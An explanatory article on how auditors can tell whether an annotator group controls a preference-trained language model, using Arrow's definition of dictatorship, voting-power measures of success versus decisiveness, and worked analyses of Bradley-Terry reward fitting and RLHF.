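# Confusing majority agreement with dictatorship when auditing preference-trained models

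## What would it mean for one annotator group to dictate a model's behaviour?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. People called annotators compare possible replies, and the developer tunes the model towards the kind they prefer. Annotators often disagree, so researchers audit finished models to find out whose preferences the models follow. Suppose an audit finds that a model's choices match those of one group, say the nurses among the annotators, on 95 percent of prompts. This does not show that the nurses control the model, because if nurses mostly want what everyone else wants, a model that follows the majority will match them just as often.

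Testing whether one annotator group dictates a model's behaviour requires a definition of "dictator". Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences turn into collective decisions, has had an exact one since 1950, but it needs some adapting before it applies to a trained model.

### From paired responses to a tuned model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a second neural network, to give each response a numerical score, so that the scores predict the annotators' picks. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm tunes the language model to produce responses that score highly. Some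 developers collect rankings instead of pairwise choices, and some skip the separate reward model, but the result is still a preference-trained model.

The fit normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers $a$ is

$$p(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

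Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. So if 73 of 100 annotators prefer $a$, and no other data affect the scores, the fit puts $a$ about one point ahead. The formula does not depend on who the 73 were. Standard RLHF fits one set of parameters to the pooled labels, "ignoring who produced them", as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) puts it. The training code gives nurses no special privilege, so if they do control the model, their control must come from the data.

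An annotator group is a set of raters who share a trait. Each group counts as one voter and votes for whatever most of its members choose. A profile lists every group's vote on a given choice. The majority of the others is the response that most annotators outside the group under test prefer. A contested prompt is one on which the tested group's vote differs from the majority of the others.

Suppose 20 of 100 annotators are nurses, and all 100 choose between a cautious and a blunt reply to a prompt about vaccine side effects. Fifteen nurses prefer the cautious reply, while 50 of the other 80 annotators prefer the blunt one. The prompt is contested because the nurses' majority vote differs from that of the other annotators. Across all 100 annotators, the blunt reply wins 55 to 45.

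### Arrow's dictator

The definition comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, called a rule for collective choice dictatorial if there is an individual whose strict preference for $x$ over $y$ always becomes society's preference, "regardless of the orderings of all individuals other than i". The modern wording, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), makes the role of profiles explicit. There is one person $d$ such that, for every profile the rule has to handle and every pair of alternatives, if $d$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then so does society. ("Strictly" leaves a small gap: where the dictator is indifferent, other people may decide.)

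Under Arrow's definition, a rule is a dictatorship if there is one voter whose preference matches the outcome for every profile. The voter is fixed first, and then the profiles vary. If the order is reversed, the condition becomes that for every profile, there is some voter whose preference matches the outcome, which is true of almost any rule. In a choice between two responses, it fails only if the rule overrides a unanimous vote, because if no voter wanted the winner, all of them wanted the loser.

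A small table shows the difference. Three groups of equal size, each internally unanimous, vote between responses A and B, and the majority wins.

| Prompt | Nurses | Teachers | Lawyers | Majority outcome | Groups that match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | all three |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | nurses, teachers |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | nurses, lawyers |
| 4 | B | A | A | A | teachers, lawyers |

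The other four profiles are the same with A and B exchanged. Every row has at least one matching group, so the swapped sentence is true. Arrow's sentence is false, as it should be for majority rule, because no group appears in all four rows.

Without prompt 4, an auditor would find that the nurses match the outcome 100 percent of the time. The two sentences mean the same thing when there is only a single profile, and both are still true over the first three prompts. Only prompt 4, where the teachers and lawyers both disagree with the nurses, distinguishes them.

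*Algorithmic Impact* also analyses random dictatorship, a rule that draws one person by lot and implements that person's wishes. The person drawn prevails over everyone else on that draw, but nobody prevails on every draw unless the lottery is rigged.

Arrow's definition of a dictator is useful here, but his theorem does not establish whether any particular preference-trained model has one. The theorem states that, with more than two alternatives, any rule that meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions is a dictatorship. One of those conditions requires society's comparison of two options to depend only on people's preferences between those two. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, match the usual training objective to the Borda count, which violates that condition because it gives an option credit for every rival that each voter ranks below it. *Open Problems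 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Arrow-style results as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for preference training.

### The rule and the profiles that happen to occur

Dictatorship in Arrow's sense is a property of the rule that turns preferences into outcomes, and that rule also covers combinations of preferences that never occur. An auditor has only the outcomes for the combinations that did occur, and these can be the same whether a voter dictated them or merely happened to prefer them.

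Social choice theorists ran into this problem when they tried to state Arrow's conditions for a single profile. Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that a "dictator" at one profile may just be someone who "turns out to be on the winning side on all issues" in a perfectly democratic process. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) describe a five-member committee that uses majority rule, where three members have identical preferences. All three are dictators by the single-profile definition. Feldman and Serrano call such dictators innocuous, and the definition plainly no longer measures power if one committee can have three dictators.

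Observing more profiles would not by itself solve this problem. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of Zelig, a man who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. He joins a three-member committee that decides by majority. Whatever Zelig strictly prefers, his neighbour prefers too, so it wins by at least two votes to one, and Zelig satisfies Arrow's definition of a dictator over every profile that can arise. With three alternatives, there are 338 such profiles by the count in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (325 if one counts only once the cases in which the other two members agree). An auditor could observe them all, find Zelig on the winning side each time, and still be unable to tell from the data that he is a follower, because his preferences never conflict with those of both other members at once and so he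 never meets a contested prompt in the sense above.

A second gap is easier to miss. Arrow's profiles are alternative preferences that the same people might have had over the same options, but an auditor has only the preferences the annotators actually hold, and gets variety by changing the prompt. According to the encyclopedia entry, variety among the alternatives does not substitute for variety among preferences. To treat a thousand prompts as a thousand profiles, the auditor must assume that whenever the groups divide the same way on two prompts, the model sides with the same groups on both. Feldman and Serrano call this assumption neutrality, and their single-profile theorems depend on it. Majority voting satisfies neutrality, but a trained model may well not. For example, nurses could prevail on medical prompts and lose every dispute about tax. Extending a finding of control from one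 subject to another therefore requires separate evidence.

### Carrying the definition over to a trained model

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how preference training differs from an election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theory often assumes that each voter ranks them all. In preference training, the alternatives are infinitely many pairs of a prompt and a response, and each annotator judges only a few. Training must also produce a function that can score responses no one has labelled, whereas an election produces only a winner or a short list of winners. Dai and Fleisig therefore define the "voting rule" as a function from any prompt-response pair to a number, and they restate several classical conditions to fit this definition. Unanimity, for instance, requires that if every voter favours one alternative over another by more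 than a margin ε, the rule scores the favoured one higher by more than ε.

They do not restate dictatorship, but the same approach works for it, with three changes to Arrow's wording.

Groups take the place of individuals because a single annotator labels too little to be worth testing, while a group produces enough labels to use. However, a group's vote doesn't show how divided its members were. A group that splits 11 to 9 casts the same vote as one that is unanimous.

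The definition also has to tolerate errors. Under Arrow's definition, a single counterexample shows that a voter is not a dictator. Reward models fit their data imperfectly and language models sample their replies partly at random, so no group could ever dictate to a real model by that standard. A de facto dictator is therefore a group whose choice the model follows, within a stated error rate, whatever the other groups prefer. The error rate has to hold separately for each way the other groups might vote, including when they all oppose the group, because an average over all prompts can hide consistent losses on contested ones. Suppose 50 prompts in 1,000 are contested, and the model's output goes against the nurses' choice on all 50 but matches it on the other 950. The overall error rate is only 5 percent, even though the nurses lost every dispute.

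The last change is that labels on one prompt can affect the model's behaviour on others. Under majority voting, the result on one question depends only on the votes on that question. A reward model generalizes, so labels on one prompt move the scores on others. The prompts in an audit may have had no labels in training, and nurses could get their way on a prompt that no nurse saw. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, notes that the voting rule a training run implements also depends on which annotators judged which pairs. "Whatever the other groups prefer" must therefore cover the other groups' labels throughout the training data, as well as their opinions on the prompt being audited. The claim that nurses dictate means that the model would still choose what the nurses choose if the developer retrained it with the nurses' labels unchanged and the other groups' labels changed. Nobody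 can try every possible set of labels, so for the claim to be usable, the auditor has to state the range of changes it covers.

### Tracking a majority, being one, and beating one

An agreement rate is the share of all audited prompts on which the model's choice matches the group's. It does not distinguish between three situations that call for different responses.

In the first, the group usually agrees with the majority. Twenty nurses among 100 annotators usually want what most of the other 80 want, and the model follows the majority. The model therefore often does what the nurses want, but that doesn't mean they can change what it does. When they disagree with most of the others, the model usually follows the others, as it did on the vaccine prompt.

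Suppose instead that the developer recruited 60 nurses and 40 other people. If the nurses all agree, majority rule follows their preference on every prompt, whatever the other 40 prefer, so they meet the definition of a de facto dictator. Their power comes entirely from their numbers and depends on their voting together. If they split 35 to 25 and the other 40 side with the 25, the majority of nurses lose 65 to 35. At least 51 of the 60 must agree to guarantee a win. A complaint about this model should be about recruitment, since the rule would give any other 60 annotators the same power. That complaint may still be serious, because a majority of the annotators can be a small minority of the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative pool of contractors does not optimize society's preferences.

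In the remaining case, 20 nurses want one response, most of the other 80 annotators want the other, and the model repeatedly produces the nurses' choice, even when they are heavily outnumbered. Most people have this case in mind when they hear that a group controls a model, and following the majority cannot explain it.

All three models can behave identically on uncontested prompts. On contested prompts, a group that merely tracks the majority mostly loses, so the auditor can identify it. But 60 united nurses and 20 who override everyone else both win on contested prompts. To tell these two cases apart, the auditor needs to know how many annotators were on each side, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

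## Why can a group without influence agree with the model almost all the time?

The theory of voting power, the part of social choice theory that measures how much say a voting rule gives each voter, distinguishes between success and decisiveness. A voter is successful when the outcome matches her vote, and decisive when changing only her vote would have changed the outcome.

Das and Rezek (2018), in *Voting Power*, illustrate the difference between being successful and being decisive with eleven voters who decide by simple majority. If a motion passes 8 to 3, each supporter is successful but not decisive, because the motion would still pass 7 to 4 if she changed her mind. If it passes 6 to 5, each supporter is also decisive, because the motion would fail if she changed her mind.

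### Power and luck

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry published an article called "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Barry defined power, in words that *power and luck* (2012) quotes from him, as an individual's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction the individual desires. Someone who gets the desired outcome without that ability is lucky. Barry's equation is that success equals decisiveness plus luck, and *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) gives it a precise form:

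$$S = D + L$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the outcome matches the voter's vote, $D$ is the probability that she is decisive, and $L$ is the probability that she is successful without being decisive. The equation holds for any pattern of voting, provided extra support never hurts a proposal. Calling $L$ "luck" is slightly misleading, because this kind of success need not be random. A group that shares the majority's tastes will predictably be lucky in this sense on nearly every prompt. *Success versus decisiveness* suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better name.

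A person can get the outcomes she wants entirely by luck. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) gives the example of a citizen who has no right to vote but whose preferences happen to match the majority's. She gets the policies she wants, but she would get the same policies if she wanted something else.

A vote does not guarantee any decisiveness either. Between 1958 and 1972, the six members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, cast weighted votes in their Council of Ministers. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could tip the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all the other weights were even. On these proposals Luxembourg's $D$ was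 zero, however often it was on the winning side. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) adds that the country did have some power under other rules in the same treaty. For instance, when the Council took a weighted vote without a Commission proposal, at least four of the six countries also had to approve, so Luxembourg could pass a measure that otherwise had only the three large countries' support.

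Success still matters. *Success versus decisiveness* argues that voters often have more reason to care about getting the result they voted for than about having caused it. Similarly, a high agreement rate is good evidence that a model suits the nurses, whether or not they influenced it.

### When agreement does measure influence

An auditor could calculate influence from an agreement rate if everyone voted yes or no independently and with equal probability. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist. In 1946 Penrose assumed this kind of "random voting" and defined a voter's power as the amount by which her chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who did not know of Penrose's work, measured power by the fraction of all possible combinations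 of votes in which a voter can alter the outcome by changing her vote. This fraction, now called the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, equals $D$ when every combination is equally likely.

Under random voting, Penrose's definition and Banzhaf's are two versions of the same quantity. Whether a voter is decisive depends only on how the others vote. When she is decisive, which happens with probability $D$, she always gets her way. When she is not, the other votes have already settled the outcome, and her own vote, which is as good as a coin flip, matches it half the time. Therefore

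$$S = D + \frac{1 - D}{2} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

With three voters under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so $D = 1/2$. The formula then gives $S = 3/4$. Counting the cases gives the same result. The three voters can vote in eight ways, and the outcome differs from a given voter's choice only in the two where both of the others oppose her, so it matches her choice in the other six.

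Solving for $D$ gives $D = 2S - 1$, so an auditor can calculate influence from the agreement rate. For example, if three committee members vote by flipping coins and one of them agrees with the committee's decision 75 percent of the time, the auditor could correctly conclude that this voter was decisive half the time.

This relation encouraged theorists to treat success and decisiveness as the same thing. *Success versus decisiveness* quotes a 2004 paper by Hosli and Machover that calls the two concepts "virtually identical", and then proves that the relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. For a single voter, the derivation above requires her vote to be a fair coin flip that is independent of everyone else's. Otherwise, it will not match the outcome exactly half the time when she isn't decisive. Annotator groups' votes are not independent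 coin flips. The groups read the same pair of responses, and if one response contains an obvious mistake, most of them will prefer the other.

### What happens when votes are correlated

Suppose a group has no vote, but its preferences match the outcome 94 percent of the time. Then $S = 0.94$ and $D = 0$. An auditor who applied the formula anyway would calculate $D = 2 \times 0.94 - 1 = 0.88$ and conclude that the group decides 88 percent of outcomes.

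The error is also large for people who do have votes. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, compares random voting with a model in which voters' opinions are correlated. In the correlated model, each proposal has a random popularity between 0 and 100 percent, and each voter supports it with that probability. Some votes are close and others are lopsided, so this model describes annotators' votes on pairs of responses much better than random voting does.

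With 101 voters and majority rule, Kirsch's formulas give each voter about an 8 percent chance of being decisive and about a 54 percent chance of being successful under random voting. In the correlated model, those chances are about 1 percent and about 75 percent. Success stays near 75 percent however many voters there are, because a voter usually belongs to the more popular side. Applying $D = 2S - 1$ to that 75 percent gives a decisiveness of about 50 percent, roughly fifty times the true figure.

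In Kirsch's most extreme case, everyone always votes the same way. With three or more voters, each is then always successful and never decisive, yet the formula gives each a $D$ of 1. This is the earlier committee with several "innocuous" dictators, with a probability now assigned to each.

Success and decisiveness can even rank voters in opposite orders. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe five voters who decide by majority. Voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with 4 and 5, but sometimes with voter 1. If they side with voter 1 on 20 percent of votes, she wins only those votes, but she is decisive in all of them because each is won by 3 to 2. Voter 5 wins the other 80 percent, always by 4 to 1. He is never decisive, because his side would win without him and his vote cannot change the result when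 it loses. Judged by agreement rate, voter 5 looks four times as powerful as voter 1. The formula gives voter 1 an impossible probability of being decisive, minus 60 percent.

### Why it doesn't help that the model changes when the group does

An auditor might reply that the outcome does move with the group's vote. The model usually produces response A when the nurses prefer A, and B when they prefer B. Das and Rezek propose a measure of influence that looks suited to this. It is the probability of an outcome when a voter does all she can to bring it about, minus its probability when she does all she can to prevent it.

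The result depends on where the two probabilities come from. Suppose an auditor estimates them from the voteless group above, and the 94 percent match holds whichever response the group prefers. The outcome is then A on 94 percent of prompts where the group prefers A and on 6 percent where it prefers B, so the difference is again 0.88. But the two percentages come from different prompts, and the other annotators' preferences also differed between them. If the group changed its preference on a single prompt while the others kept theirs, the outcome would stay the same and the difference would be zero.

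Ingham and Kolodny explain the mistake with a man, Jones, who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain is likely on days when he prays and unlikely on other days, but his praying doesn't change the chance of rain on any given day. In their words, "Probabilistic dependence does not imply counterfactual dependence." They conclude that a test of a voter's power must hold the other votes fixed.

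The political theorist Arash Abizadeh disagrees. He argues that members of a lasting majority have a real "power of numbers", because they can count on others who are disposed to act with them, and that dismissing their success as luck overlooks the injustice done to a permanent minority. Ingham and Kolodny answer that his argument works only if one assumes that whatever changed one majority member's mind would have changed the other members' minds too, an assumption that would also give Jones power over the weather.

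An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even if Abizadeh is right, the nurses would share the power of numbers with every other group that usually votes with the majority. That might support a complaint on behalf of the annotators who are regularly outvoted, but it couldn't show that the nurses in particular dictate what the model does.

### An audit of 1,000 prompts

The same problem appears in an audit with realistic error rates. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 prompts, each with two possible responses, to find out whether an annotator group, G, controls it. G and the majority of the other annotators prefer the same response on 940 prompts. The model produces that response on 893 of them, or 95 percent, and the other response on 47. G and the majority disagree on the remaining 60 prompts, where the model produces G's choice on 9 and the majority's on 51.

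The model therefore agrees with G on 893 + 9 = 902 prompts, or 90.2 percent. It agrees with the majority of the others on 893 + 51 = 944, or 94.4 percent.

Now suppose the model had sided with G on 57 of the 60 contested prompts and behaved as before on the rest. G's win rate on contested prompts would have risen from 15 to 95 percent, but its overall agreement rate would have risen by only 4.8 points, to 95.0 percent.

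The reason is that contested prompts are only a small share of the audit. If $c$ is the share of prompts that are contested, $f$ is the rate at which the model follows a shared choice, and $w$ is G's win rate on contested prompts, then

$$\text{agreement with G} = (1 - c)f + cw$$

With $c = 0.06$, an 80-point rise in $w$ raises G's agreement rate by 0.06 × 80 = 4.8 points. If $f$ stays at 95 percent, that rate can only range from 89.3 percent, when G loses every dispute, to 95.3 percent, when it wins them all.

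An auditor also can't assume that a lower agreement rate means less control. Another model in the table makes more errors on the shared prompts, following the common choice on 846 of the 940, but agrees with G on 56 of the 60 contested prompts.

| Model | Follows the shared choice (of 940) | Sides with G (of 60) | Agreement with G | Agreement with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
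| Mostly sides with the others | 893 | 9 | 90.2% | 94.4% |
| Mostly sides with G | 893 | 57 | 95.0% | 89.6% |
| Mostly sides with G, more errors | 846 | 56 | 90.2% | 85.0% |

The top and bottom rows have the same agreement rate with G, although G loses most disputes in one and wins nearly all of them in the other. Penrose's formula would give G a $D$ of about 0.80 in both.

Also reporting the model's agreement with the majority of the others helps. The shared prompts contribute equally to both rates, so the difference between the rates depends only on the contested prompts. If agreement with G is lower, G lost more disputes than it won. However, the gap can't exceed the share of contested prompts, which is 6 points here, and a reader could easily mistake 90.2 and 94.4 percent for two versions of the same result.

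A group with no influence could have scored about as high. Suppose the developer had deleted all of G's labels, and the model followed the majority of the other annotators without error. It would still agree with G on the 940 prompts where G and that majority have the same preference, which is the case of $S = 0.94$ and $D = 0$ described earlier. If the model instead departed from the majority on 5 percent of prompts of every kind, it would agree with G on 893 shared prompts and 3 contested ones, or 89.6 percent overall. The observed 90.2 percent is less than one point higher. The model did side with G on 9 contested prompts rather than 3, but whether the extra 6 reflect influence depends on how evenly the other annotators split on the contested prompts, and on how much the count could vary by chance when there are only 60 of them.

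### Leaving the group out of the majority

These calculations compare G with the majority of the other annotators rather than the majority of all annotators. G's own votes count towards the overall majority, and if there are enough of them, G will agree with that majority because it helped create it.

In the earlier example of 20 nurses among 100 annotators, suppose 45 of the other 80 prefer a blunt reply to some prompt and 35 prefer a cautious one. All 20 nurses prefer the cautious reply, so it wins 55 to 45. Under majority rule the nurses were decisive, because the blunt reply would have won 65 to 35 if they had voted for it. But an auditor who compares the nurses with all 100 annotators will find that they agreed with the majority and will classify the prompt as uncontested, which excludes from the test the kind of prompt on which the nurses' votes changed the result.

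The standard definitions avoid this problem because they hold the other votes fixed and test whether one voter can change the outcome. In Penrose's account, a voter under majority rule is decisive when "the remaining voters are equally divided". Basteck and Lojkine define a person's influence through her "menu", the set of outcomes she can bring about by varying her stated preferences while everyone else's stay fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, her menu contains both outcomes only if there is no majority without her. Similarly, a group of 20 that votes together is decisive when one side's lead among the other voters is smaller than 20.

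Penrose also calculated the power of what he called a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together while everyone else votes at random. If the 20 nurses are such a bloc and the other 80 annotators vote at random, majority rule makes the nurses decisive on about 97 percent of prompts. The nurses match the majority of all 100 annotators about 98 percent of the time, but they match the majority of the other 80 only half the time, leaving ties aside. When they disagree with the majority of the other 80, they still win about 96 percent of the time, because the others' lead is rarely as large as 20. An auditor who used the majority of all 100 would find hardly any contested prompts. On those few, a model that followed majority rule would side against the nurses every time, and the auditor would conclude that they had no influence.

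## How could preference training give one group real control?

Under majority rule, 20 nurses who vote together can beat 80 other annotators if the 80 are closely divided. In the simplest case, fitting a reward model in preference training amounts to a vote, though not an explicit one, and we can calculate exactly when a minority wins.

### Two responses and one pool of labels

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, $a$ and $b$, and training can give each one any score without affecting the score of any other response. Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour $a$, and let $\Delta = r(a) - r(b)$ be the gap between the two scores. The Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator picks $a$ is then $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. Training looks for the gap that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimizing the loss

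$$L(\Delta) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p) \log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$$

The derivative of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share. Solving $\sigma(\Delta) = p$ gives

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The gap is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so the response with more labels gets the higher score. This is majority rule over labels rather than over people, so an annotator who labels the same pair twice counts twice.

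Now suppose that group G supplies a share $w$ of the labels and all its members prefer $a$, while a majority $s$ of the other labels favour $b$. Response $a$ receives $w + (1 - w)(1 - s)$ of the labels and $b$ receives $(1 - w)s$. G therefore tips the pair when

$$w > (1 - w)(2s - 1)$$

The right-hand side is the others' lead as a share of all labels. If G supplies 20 percent of the labels, it wins only when $s$ is below 62.5 percent. If 60 percent of the other labels favour $b$, then $a$ gets 20 + 32 = 52 percent and wins with a gap of 0.08. If 70 percent of them favour $b$, then $a$ gets 20 + 24 = 44 percent and loses with a gap of −0.24.

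A divided group has less power. If only a share $u$ of G's labels favour $a$, the left-hand side shrinks to $w(2u - 1)$. The table gives the largest majority that G can overcome.

| G's share of the labels | G wins if united and $s$ is below | G wins if split 75–25 and $s$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 75.0% |
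| 60% | always wins | 87.5% |

In the earlier vaccine example, 50 of the 80 other annotators (62.5 percent) preferred the blunt reply. If all 20 nurses had voted against it, the vote would have been tied, but they split 15 to 5 against it and the blunt reply won.

A group with 20 percent of the labels should win some contested prompts even if training gives it no special treatment. But if it wins on a pair against a 70 percent majority, the labels on that pair cannot explain the win.

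### How a narrow lead becomes consistent behaviour

Training then uses the reward model's scores to change the language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that, in an idealized case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response $y$ by $e^{t\,r(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $r(y)$ is the response's score and $t$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. With two responses, this multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by $(p/(1-p))^t$.

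Suppose G wins with 52 percent of the labels and the starting model produces both responses equally often. The trained model then produces $a$ 52 percent of the time with $t = 1$, 69 percent with $t = 10$, and 98 percent with $t = 50$. The group's lead in the labels is four points in each case, but an auditor who sees only the model trained with $t = 50$ could easily think that the group had overwhelming influence.

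The starting model matters too. If it produced $b$ 99 times as often as $a$, then even with $t = 50$ the trained model would produce $a$ only about 36 percent of the time. The reward model would score G's preferred response, $a$, higher, but the language model would usually produce $b$, so audits of the two could give different results.

Some developers replace the individual labels on a pair of responses with a single majority-vote label before training. This doesn't change which response wins, but if a group tips the vote to 52–48, training favors its preferred response as strongly as if the vote had been unanimous.

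### What a third response changes

With three or more responses, one response can score lower than another even though most annotators prefer it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, which here is the share of labels a response wins against each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a score for each response that training can set independently.

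Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses $a$, $b$, $c$, and the other 40 rank them $b$, $a$, $c$. Response $a$ gets 60 percent of the labels against $b$ and 100 percent against $c$, for an average of 80 percent. Response $b$ averages 70, so $a$ wins. But if the 40 falsely claim to prefer $c$ to $a$, the average for $a$ falls to 60 while $b$ still averages 70, so $b$ wins.

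Forty annotators could not have beaten a united 60 with only two responses, but adding a third response that nobody likes lets any united group that supplies more than a third of the labels beat a united majority. The evidence would be labels that favour $c$ over $a$, which an auditor could mistake for an unusual but sincere taste.

A minority that reports its preferences honestly can also benefit from how often the developer draws each response for comparison. Suppose 80 annotators rank the responses $c$, $a$, $b$, and 20 rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. The 80 prefer $a$ to $b$, and $a$ gets the higher score if the developer draws all three responses equally often. But if $c$ makes up more than 60 percent of the draws, $b$ overtakes $a$, because the scores then depend mostly on comparisons with $c$, which 20 annotators rank below $b$ and none rank below $a$.

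*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a similar construction with an even smaller minority. In its example $c$ still has the highest score, but the starting model almost never produces it, and training has to keep the new model close to the starting one. The choice is effectively between $a$ and $b$, and the trained model produces the minority's favourite. Near-duplicates can have the same effect as frequent draws, because ten paraphrases of $c$ mean ten times as many comparisons with it. Whoever supplies the candidate responses can therefore affect the outcome without labeling anything.

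Gölz and colleagues use this example to study distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction a model could have achieved to the average it does achieve. Their bounds depend on $\beta$, which measures how reliably annotators pick the response they like better. At $\beta = 5$, an annotator who gets the maximum satisfaction from one response and none from the other picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

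If the model doesn't have to stay close to its starting point, the distortion of standard RLHF is at most about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$, and for large $\beta$ it grows at least in proportion to $\beta$. If the model does have to stay close, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to win head-to-head comparisons against other possible models instead of scoring responses. Its distortion is at most about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ in both settings.

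These bounds describe the worst populations the theorists could construct and do not measure any deployed model. Distortion also doesn't measure control, since a model can serve people badly on average without following any particular group.

### What happens when responses share parameters

Real reward models compute all scores from the same parameters, which is why labels on one prompt can move the scores on others.

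Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training can violate Pareto optimality, or unanimity, by giving the lower score to a response that everyone prefers. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that training chooses only the weights, and that every annotator ranks every response.

The example uses two abstract features, which we can think of as length and politeness. There are three replies: a long polite one, a medium polite one and a short blunt one. Each has a near-copy that is slightly shorter, and the copy of the short reply is also very slightly more polite. Most annotators prefer longer replies but care even more about politeness, while the rest want shorter ones. Everyone therefore prefers the copy of the short reply to the original, the majority because it is more polite and the rest because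 it is shorter.

Most of the comparisons, however, are between replies of very different lengths. If 60 percent of annotators belong to the larger camp, the Bradley-Terry fit puts a weight of about 0.27 on length and almost none on politeness. Since the copy is slightly shorter, it scores lower than the original, although no annotator wanted that ranking. This error adds very little to the fit's loss because the two replies are nearly identical.

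The same example violates pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires training to produce any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the reward model can produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority-vote labels restores this condition. But they also prove that, in their setting, any method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate Pareto optimality.

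Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach more favourable conclusions because they give each response a free score.

| Source | Scores | Labels | Pairwise majority consistency | Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Weighted sum of fixed features | Every annotator's full ranking | Can fail | Can fail |
| Ge and colleagues | Weighted sum of fixed features | Majority vote on each pair | Holds | Can fail |
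| Xiao and colleagues | Free for each response | One annotator's label on each pair | Holds | Can fail |
| Xiao and colleagues | Free for each response | Majority vote on each pair, from full rankings | Holds | Holds |

Xiao and colleagues argue that the third row describes common practice, because paying two people to label every comparison would double the cost. They offer this as a reason RLHF works well despite its theoretical flaws. But if each pair has only one label, the "majority" on that pair is a single person. If nurses label all the medical pairs, the theorem guarantees only that the model matches the nurses' choices there, regardless of what the other annotators would have said.

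All of these failures can happen without a dominant group. In the example with the short replies, the model goes against a unanimous preference even though nobody gains from it. So if a group with 20 percent of the labels beats a majority of 70 percent on some prompt, labels on other prompts may have happened to push the scores in the smaller group's favour. Consistent wins would be harder to explain this way, although a group could also produce them by supplying many labels on related prompts.

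### The routes to control and the evidence they leave

**Supplying most of the labels.** A united group that supplies more than half of the labels wins every pair in the two-response case, even if most annotators are outside the group. For example, 20 nurses supply most of the labels if each of them labels more than four times as many pairs as each of 80 colleagues. A count of labels per annotator would reveal this, if the developer recorded who labelled what. The developer has to break the count down by topic, since a group can supply few labels overall but nearly all of those on medicine.

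Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college admissions chatbot that learns from customer feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The wealthy students have this effect only because they are the majority, and nobody intends to exclude anyone.

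Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) claim in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* to demonstrate this kind of majority dominance, but their design cannot show it. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise replies, one detailed and one technical, and raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time. The raters produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single reward model trained on the pooled labels matched one group's choices 56.2 percent of the time and the other two groups' 41.2 and 40.3 percent.

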